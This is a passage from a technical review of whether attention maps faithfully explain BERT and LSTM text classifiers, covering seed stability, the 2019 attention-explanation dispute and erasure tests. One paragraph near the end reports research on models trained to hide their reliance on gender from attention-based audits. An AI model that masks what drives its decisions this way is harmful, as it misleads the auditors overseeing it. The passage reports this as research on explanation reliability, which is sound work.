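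Randomising only BERT's classification layer leaves every attention weight unchanged, because BERT computes attention before that layer. A plain attention map would therefore look the same for a working classifier and for one whose last layer contains random numbers. A useful control for attention must also change the layers below. Restoring their pre-trained weights would show what fine-tuning added to the map, and randomising them would show how much of the map comes from the architecture and the text alone.

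### What retrained BERT models show

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran both comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of each, using four datasets. The explanations they compared did not include attention maps. For each pair of explanations, they took the top quarter of the words from each and divided the number of words in both selections by the number in at least one. Two random selections would overlap by about 14% on this measure.

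| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The explanations of two trained models agree far better than chance, but with plain gradients, a trained model's explanations agree just as well with those of an untrained model. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the transformer, which left most of the "untrained" network the same as the trained one. A plain attention map would therefore have had an overlap of 100% in this control.

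They also found that removing the words an explanation ranked highest changed an untrained model's prediction sooner than removing random words did. They count this as a failure, but an untrained model's predictions still depend on its input, and a faithful method should identify the words that affect them.

*More Than Words* (2021) repeated the tests with scores for whole sentences. With SHAP, sentence scores were more stable than word scores across retrained models in 8 of 12 cases, so a coarser map may depend less on the random seed.

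*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) includes an attention map. To compute it, Wu and Ong start with one unit of relevance and pass it back through the layers in proportion to the attention weights, much like rollout without the residual connection. They fine-tuned BERT from two different initialisations on each dataset and correlated the two models' word scores.

| Dataset | Gradients | Gradient × input | Relevance propagation | Attention |
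|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Long film reviews | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The attention map was fairly stable, but it was the least stable of the four methods on every dataset. In the 2025 papers, by contrast, AMV came first. These figures are rough because they come from only two models per dataset, with no untrained control. Wu and Ong also do not make clear whether they correlated the scores within each text or pooled all the texts. Pooling would tend to raise the correlation for attention, since its scores are generally larger in short texts. Despite its stability, the map was not informative, because deleting words in the order of their attention scores reduced accuracy about as much as deleting random words.

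*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that attention changes little between pre-training seeds. The researchers compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their pre-training seed, after training a separate network to align each pair. Fine-tuning doubled the largest distance between the models' deep-layer vectors, from about 0.06 to 0.12, but left the attention distances at roughly 0.0002 to 0.0004. They conclude that attention is far less sensitive to the seed than the vectors are. The raw distances are weak support for this, because attention weights may simply be smaller numbers. The change during fine-tuning is better evidence, and it suggests that models with similar attention can still process a text differently. This is a problem for a score that uses attention to measure how similarly two models reason. However, their description doesn't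 make it entirely clear whether they compared attention weights or the trained matrices that produce them.

The largest seed studies use relevance propagation. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, with 200 random seeds to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. For two short news texts that the models labelled the same way, the average correlations between models' explanations were only 0.15 and 0.39. Among the 50 most accurate models, they were slightly higher, at 0.18 and 0.47.

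In one article, the maps from two seeds highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the map from a third highlighted the political actors, such as the government and the European Union. Bogaert and colleagues call these attention maps, but the scores come from a form of relevance propagation that also uses gradients, so their results don't show how much plain attention varies.

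In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (March 2026) found that the stability of explanations depends strongly on the task. They fine-tuned 200 models for each task, selected those with equivalent accuracy, and correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. This gives higher figures than comparing models in pairs, because averaging cancels out individual models' peculiarities. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the correlation with the average of many models is about √*r*. A result of 0.7 on this measure therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between pairs, and Bogaert and colleagues' pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would become about 0.4 and 0.6.

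In the simplest task, the models classified ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". The explanations were almost identical across seeds and highlighted the name. Shuffling the words made the explanations slightly less stable. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that the label depended only on whether "John" was present. Stability fell to about 0.7 for the sentences without "John".

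Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks: sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, and separating news from opinion. Stability differed more between these tasks than in the other experiments. They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

Older studies found that attention itself differed greatly between seeds, but they tested other kinds of network. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent networks with ten seeds and found that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Their networks had a single attention layer close to the output, so these figures may not apply to BERT. *SEAT* also reports unstable attention across seeds in a recurrent network, and researchers in the 2019 dispute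 used eight seeds as a baseline.

### Different explanations or different models?

If two seeds produce different maps, the maps may be unreliable, or the models may really use different words. Zafar and colleagues regard such differences as a failure of the explanation method. They rely on implementation invariance, the principle that two models with the same output for every input should have the same explanation. Bogaert and colleagues mention the objection that two different procedures can reach the same result.

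Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. Whether removing "dull" would change the prediction depends only on inputs and outputs, so the answer must be the same for two models that give the same output for every input. The two models may still arrive at that prediction in different ways.

Retrained models rarely meet the condition. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that changing the fine-tuning seed alters about 8% of predictions on a large set of sentence pairs. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that models with the same training loss can perform noticeably differently on test data. Two models may also agree on a text for different reasons. In "a dull, badly acted film", either "dull" or "badly" could be enough for a negative label, so two maps that highlight different words could both be right. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy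 is one cause of the disagreement they found.

Loncour and colleagues' experiments with names show that the form of the explanation can also cause differences between seeds. When the only difference between the classes was "John" or "James", every model had to rely on the name, and the explanations agreed. Relevance propagation therefore doesn't produce large differences between seeds by itself. The explanations varied for the sentences without "John", even though the models presumably all relied on the absence of that name. A map can highlight only words that are present. Bogaert and colleagues likewise suspect that one score per word is too simple for models that use many kinds of features.

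If the attention maps of models A and B highlight different words in the same text, a developer could test whether the models use different words. The developer removes the words highlighted for A, records how far each model's probability falls, and then does the same with the words highlighted for B. If the models use different words, each model's probability should fall more when its own highlighted words are removed. If each removal affects both models in the same way, the maps differ for some other reason. None of these seed studies reports such a test for attention maps.

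Someone repairing a single classifier may not need its map to match those from other seeds, as long as it is faithful to that classifier. Agreement between maps matters more when people use them to learn about the texts. To do this, Bogaert and colleagues looked for words that ranked among the top hundred in at least five of ten models. For news articles, these included days of the week and verbs such as "indique" ("indicates"). They used these patterns to add nine features to a much simpler classifier, and its accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8% to 80.6%.

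## Testing whether the weights are tied to the prediction

An attention map can be stable and still be unconnected to the prediction. A more direct test is to change the attention weights, keeping the text and the trained network fixed, and check whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace ran this test in February 2019 and concluded that attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the test did not support such a broad conclusion.

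Most networks in the dispute were recurrent, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at each word. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at one word can hold information about all the others. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum:

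$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \qquad \hat{y} = \text{output}(h_\alpha)$$

Such a network has one set of attention weights per text, so there is no layer, head or row to choose. It also has no residual connection carrying information around the attention layer. In these respects, its attention weights are easier to use as an explanation than BERT's.

### Correlation with other measures

Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to correlate with other measures of a word's importance. For each text, they calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two such measures, gradients (computed with the attention weights held fixed) and leave-one-out scores.

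For contrast, they repeated the gradient comparison with an averaging encoder, a much simpler network that computes each word's vector without using the neighbouring words. The table gives the mean correlation for each of six classification tasks, or a range where the means for the two classes differ.

| Task | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
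| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia type, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

If no words have tied scores, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.08 means 54%, and 0.65 means about 83%.

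Irrelevant words add noise to Kendall's tau, so the low values might not show how well the measures agree on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace replied that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. But those two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average, in every task except one that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Mixing words in the vectors may be one cause of the low agreement, because attention matches the other measures fairly well in the averaging encoder, where each vector represents one word, but much less well when the vectors mix words.

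### Shuffled and opposite weights

The second expectation was that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a text, shuffled the weights among them 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output as a total variation distance. With two labels, this distance is the change in the probability of either label. In many texts the median change was small even though one word had a large weight. For the film review whose map highlights "waste", it was 0.006.

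They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. In simplified form, the search for alternative weights $\tilde\alpha$ is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69, and TVD is the total variation distance. For text classification, ε was 0.01. The full procedure searches for several alternatives at once and favors ones that differ from each other.

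For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the original ones by close to the maximum divergence. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the model still gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight.

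### Why a prediction can survive new weights

A word can determine the prediction even if the attention weight at its position hardly affects it. Suppose each hidden state for "what a waste" is reduced to one number, with negative numbers counting against the film. The network turns the weighted sum of these numbers, *z*, into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

| Network | Hidden states (what, a, waste) | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
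|---|---|---|---|
| Words kept separate | 0, 0, −3 | 8.3% | 42.6% |
| Words mixed | −2, −2.5, −3 | 5.5% | 10.4% |

Moving the largest weight from "waste" to "what" changes the probability by 34 percentage points in the first network and by only 5 in the second. But if "waste" is the only source of the negative numbers in both networks, deleting it would raise the probability to 50% in either one. So "waste" caused the prediction even in the second, mixed network, where moving the weight makes little difference because the word's content has reached every position.

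If shuffling the attention weights barely changes the prediction, that is therefore evidence that the prediction did not need a large weight at a particular position, though the highlighted word may still have been important. If the mixed network's attention map correctly highlighted "waste", it would be only by luck, because weights that highlighted "what" would have worked nearly as well.

Later work supports this account. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a study in which Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct. This made the attention weights more faithful.

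### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, conceding some of the points. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing and object only to the experiments with replaced weights.

A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with all the others. One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that they bypassed this component by inserting their own weights. They also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single trained network would produce all of them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that nobody would use the alternative weights as an explanation, because the model doesn't produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge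 that the network's own attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

This objection refutes the claim that the map highlighting "was" is an equally good explanation, because the model never gave "was" that weight. The experiment is still useful, though. Replacing part of a model and observing the output is a normal way to test whether the output depends on that part, and here the output often hardly depended on the attention weights.

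Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation does not make the first one false. A review of 179 words gives the network 179 hidden states to combine into one number, and many combinations will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection too. They allowed that several explanations may be valid at once, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

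The force of this objection depends on what the map is for. If either "dull" or "badly acted" would be enough for a negative label, a map that highlights only "dull" is useful to someone who wants to know whether "dull" was enough, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the label depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly recognise this. They consider the demand for a unique explanation invalid if the aim is plausibility, but well defined if the aim is to understand how inputs lead to outputs. The objection also explains only why alternative weights do not refute a map, and gives no reason to believe the map.

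### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTMs. The simplest is to retrain the network with equal attention weights on every word. They argue that if it performs as well as before, the task is poorly suited to studying attention. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

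| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Dropping the news tasks removes the most extreme correlations in Jain and Wallace's results, 0.08 and 0.13, which came from 20 Newsgroups.

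However, a task may not need attention even though a network trained with attention relies on it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues tested the two cases separately on recurrent networks in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). On IMDB, a network that used equal weights during both training and testing lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while one that learned its weights normally and used equal weights only for testing lost 6.3 points. The losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points on Yelp reviews, and both were below one point on AG News.

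The trained IMDB and Yelp networks therefore used their attention weights to some extent, even though attention brought little overall benefit. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging an existing classifier's attention map. Average accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a predicted probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without counting as an error.

### Eight seeds and a simpler model

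Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with eight random seeds and compared the weights with the original model's. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. For diabetes records with a negative label, the weights differed a lot, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those records.

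The third test asks whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler model that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights from elsewhere. They compared equal weights, weights that the simple model learned itself, weights from the trained LSTM, and weights from an adversary, which is an LSTM trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The F1 scores were:

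| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the trained LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB and SST, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the high proportion of positive cases and partly to a few telltale words that kept the adversary closer to the original weights.

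This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A list of emotional words from a dictionary might also help the simple model classify film reviews, though it would contain no information about the LSTM. The adversary's failure is similarly limited as evidence. An adversary can put its weight on "was" and still predict correctly, because its hidden state at "was" also holds information about "waste". The simple model sees only the word "was", so it scores poorly with the same weights. That score shows that the adversary's weights are a bad guide to which words matter, but the adversary did use them to make its predictions.

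### An adversary trained as a whole

In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined the adversary itself. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this is one network that has to work for all texts and computes its own attention weights. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model and KL is another measure of how different two sets of weights are. A larger λ puts more pressure on the adversary to use different weights, at the expense of matching the original predictions. The table shows how the results change with λ on two tasks. "Change" is the average difference in predicted probability, and "divergence" is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights.

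| λ | IMDB: F1 | Change | Divergence | Diabetes: F1 | Change | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| 0.0005 | 0.905 | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.759 | 0.029 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight an IMDB adversary with an F1 score of 0.906 and a divergence of 0.405. They conclude that such adversaries exist, but Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerates how easy attention is to manipulate. At the same divergence, an adversary imitates the base model's predictions less accurately than weights found separately for each text.

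Their full results are less favourable to attention than this example. At λ = 0.001, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. A network can therefore classify film reviews equally well with almost entirely different attention. On SST, too, the attention could move nearly as far as possible with almost no loss of performance. On the diabetes task, however, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence, below the 0.706 of the LSTM trained with equal weights.

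The first row supports the other side, because with λ = 0 the adversary is trained only to copy the original predictions, and its attention still stays close to the original. Large differences appeared only when training rewarded them. So alternative attention patterns exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce them often on these tasks.

Training an adversary answers the objection that nobody has shown a real network that produces the alternative weights. It does not prove that the original attention map is wrong, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter still regard it as a warning to anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. In a later article, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they stress that the results depend on the task and advise against general conclusions.

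### Is agreement between methods a good test?

Both sides in 2019 accepted that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) challenged this assumption and compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on a text with its activity on a neutral reference. Grad-SHAP estimates SHAP scores using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP estimates them using DeepLIFT.

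They ran these methods on an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT, with five datasets, three seeds and 500 texts per model. They used raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout from the last layer's [CLS] token for DistilBERT. The table shows the mean Kendall's tau on IMDB.

| Methods compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the other five | 0.20–0.25 | 0.13–0.25 |
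| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |

On DistilBERT, hardly any methods agree except those that share most of their calculation. Even two estimates of SHAP have a correlation of only 0.11. LIME's correlations with the four methods other than attention range from 0.07 to 0.11. Rollout agrees with the other methods slightly better than LIME does, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.27 across all five datasets.

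Neely and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to require attention to agree with methods that don't agree with each other. As Chaszczewicz also points out, using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is close to ideal. There may be no single correct ranking of the words, especially in tasks with two texts. If a word in one sentence contradicts a word in the other, it is unclear which should rank higher.

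Kendall's tau can also make similar maps look unrelated, because it compares full rankings. In one SST example, almost all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet their average correlation is 0.01. Comparing only the top words might reveal more agreement, but Neely and colleagues reply that nobody has a reliable way to choose how many, and that other researchers found widespread disagreement even with that approach.

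The argument is convincing for DistilBERT but less so for the LSTM. On IMDB, the other five methods had correlations of 0.56 to 0.94 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.25 with attention. LIME alters the text and integrated gradients follows gradients, so their agreement is not just a result of shared calculations, though it doesn't prove that they are right. The other methods agreed less on pairs of texts, so the comparison is weaker evidence about attention there.

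Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task, which would test the explanations' plausibility but not their faithfulness.

### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth and colleagues thought the dispute had focused too much on classifying single texts. In the networks that Jain and Wallace used for those tasks, a word's score before scaling depends only on its own hidden state and on parameters fixed in training. Vashishth and colleagues call this a gate, which controls how much of each hidden state passes through, and argue that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning.

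Replacing the weights lowers accuracy far more on tasks with two texts, where the network computes the weights on one text using the other. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling the weights cut accuracy by 41.0 points, compared with 5.1 points on IMDB, a single-text task. On questions about short stories, the network answered 98% of a sample correctly with its own weights and 24% with shuffled ones.

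The design of the network explains much of this contrast. In the SNLI network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the output layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. If the weights are equal, the network cannot use the second sentence. Accuracy in that case fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

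The weights in such a network are tied to the prediction, but the words with the largest weights aren't necessarily the most important. But calling attention a gate doesn't show that its weights are uninformative, because a nearly closed gate keeps out most of a hidden state. Stronger evidence that they are uninformative is that predictions on single texts usually stayed nearly the same when the weights changed.

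### What carries over to BERT

The finding that attention hardly matters for classifying single texts does not carry over to BERT. Unlike in the networks that produced this finding, each token in BERT has its own query, so the weights depend on pairs of tokens and are not a simple gate. When Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and shuffled its attention weights in more and more layers, accuracy dropped substantially even on single texts.

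This experiment still does little to support the use of attention maps as explanations. Shuffling a whole layer disturbs the weights of every receiving token, including those in heads that track word order or grammar. The resulting damage shows that BERT needs its attention to process a text, which is unsurprising for a network built around it, but not that the last-layer [CLS] row, or an average over layers, ranks the words by their effect on the label.

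A closer equivalent of Jain and Wallace's test would shuffle only the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention weights. If the prediction didn't change, the result would still be hard to interpret. The residual connection carries the earlier [CLS] vector past the last attention step, and the vectors at other positions already mix information from different words. Either could preserve the prediction even if a single word had decided it.

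The problem of mixed vectors is the one that most clearly carries over to BERT, as Brunner and colleagues' measurements show. The correlations in the averaging encoder were high because it doesn't mix vectors this way, so they don't support treating BERT's attention maps as explanations.

The objection that attention weights can't be changed independently of the rest of the model applies even more strongly to BERT. Changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors that enter the next, which changes the queries and keys that determine all later weights. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' one-layer transformer, none of the sampled alternative weights could have come from the model's own queries and keys. Inserting arbitrary weights into BERT is therefore weak evidence of what a trained BERT model would do, though it can still show whether the output responds to them.

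Bibal and colleagues cite Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention weights alone can never explain a model's behaviour causally, because nobody can isolate their effect from the rest of the model. This is true of a map that shows only the weights. But an experiment can change a weight in a working model and measure the effect, which supports a causal conclusion about that model and that text only.

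*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Bibal and colleagues report a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flow scores are Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, but raw attention weights are not. This is limited support for using flow to explain predictions, because Shapley values only divide a total fairly, and the total here is the flow through the attention weights, not the model's predicted probability.

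Zhao and colleagues say the dispute has lasted so long because there are no established criteria for evaluating explanations. The studies are also hard to compare. Bibal and colleagues found that most use one or two tasks chosen by the researchers, that the networks around the attention layer differ between studies, and that few studies examine models with many attention heads.

Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT as well as older networks, so their main result applies to it directly. They showed that developers can train models to give little attention to words on which the predictions still depend, often with little loss of accuracy. People who saw attention maps from such models wrongly believed that a gender-biased occupation classifier did not use gender. These models were trained to mislead, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning hides anything. But it does show that low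 attention to "she" or "Ms." doesn't prove that a classifier ignores gender, particularly when the map comes from a developer with an interest in the result and an auditor doesn't know how the model was trained.

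## Testing whether the highlighted words matter to the prediction

The 2019 experiments changed the attention weights and kept the text the same. A developer can instead test whether "dull" caused a negative label by removing the word, which is called an erasure test. The developer ranks the words by attention, removes the top ones, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the original label falls. The developer then repeats this with random words and with the top words from other methods to see how well attention finds the words that matter.

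Attention usually beats a random order in these tests. The best alternatives usually beat attention, but some popular ones do worse. A weakness of the tests is that they give the classifier texts that nobody would write.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for erasure tests, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the highlighted words are missing. Sufficiency is the fall when all the other words are missing. If *m*(*x*) is the probability for the full text *x*, and *r* is the set of highlighted words, then

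$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a low score means the highlighted words are enough to support the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "a truly dull film" a 0.96 probability of being negative. The table compares a map that highlights "dull" with one that highlights "film".

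| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

"Dull" is the better highlight on both measures. The measures can disagree when the evidence is redundant. Removing "dull" from "a dull, badly acted film" might change the prediction little, even though "dull" alone would be enough to produce it. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that the classifier didn't use a word, especially in a long review that repeats the same opinion.

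An attention map gives every word a score, so researchers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim their measures are the best, and they say it is an open question how to measure faithfulness.

### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights instead of words. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the others so they still summed to 1, and ran the output layer again. This test is easier for attention to pass because it checks only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, and each of those vectors may already mix several words.

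"Is Attention Interpretable?" tested 24 networks, none of them transformers, on predicting topic labels for Yahoo Answers and ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half had one attention layer over all the tokens. The others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a final one over the sentences. The tests changed only the final attention layer.

Zeroing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one, and in most exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, zeroing the largest weight changed the label in about 8–12% of texts while zeroing the random weight did not. In 84–90%, neither changed the label, which is surprising because these networks usually weighted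 ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith then zeroed weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders:

- random
- by attention weight
- by gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted label's probability reacts to a change in each attention weight
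- by the gradient multiplied by the weight

Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but the gradient order was much faster. In 10 of the 16 networks that mix information between words, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order was faster outnumbered those where the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. The label often stayed the same until items with small attention weights were removed, so the few items with large weights did not fully account for it.

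Ranking by gradient has a built-in advantage in this test, because the gradient measures how the output responds to changes in the same weights that the test sets to zero. Still, it was no better than attention at finding the most important item. In 14 of the 24 networks, zeroing the item with the highest gradient changed the label less often than zeroing the item with the most attention. When items were ranked by gradient times attention, zeroing the top item changed the label more often than zeroing the item with the most attention in all 24 networks.

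The results depended heavily on how far a network mixed information between words. The label changed after fewer removals in convolutional networks, which mix only neighbouring words, than in recurrent ones. In networks without any mixing, it changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. BERT mixes words in every layer, so the results for recurrent networks are more relevant to it.

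### Training a network to pass the test

If mixing is the problem, a network that mixes less should have more faithful attention weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tested this with LSTMs on 12 datasets. They measured how similar a text's hidden states are by taking the average cosine between each state $h_i$ and the mean state $\bar h$:

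$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

A conicity near 1 means that all the states point in nearly the same direction, so almost any set of weights gives a similar weighted sum. In ordinary LSTMs, the average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. Mohankumar and colleagues built two versions of the network to lower it. One removes from each new state the part that points along the mean of the earlier states, and the other adds conicity to the training loss.

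With the second method, conicity on IMDB fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy dropped most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. Zeroing attention weights in order of size changed the predicted label much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM.

They also trained a separate program to extract a short set of words from which each network could still predict the label. On IMDB, the share of attention on these words rose from 47% to 76%, even though the extracts shrank from 22% to 17% of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, while the extracts grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the attention per extracted word fell.

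These results strongly suggest that similar hidden states are one reason why attention fails erasure tests. They don't help someone explain a classifier they already have, because the new maps explain the retrained network, not the old one. Mohankumar and colleagues left more complex models for future work.

### Masking words in BERT-family classifiers

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) tested the most common kind of attention map, last-layer [CLS] attention averaged over the heads. They fine-tuned four models on IMDB reviews and on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. For 200 texts from each dataset, they replaced the top one, three or five tokens with BERT's mask token, which marks a hidden word. The table gives the average change in confidence on IMDB, in per cent.

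| Model | Top token: SHAP | Top token: attention | Top five: SHAP | Top five: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18.4 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa | 21.3 | 13.2 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| DistilBERT | 16.9 | 10.8 | 38.5 | 26.1 |
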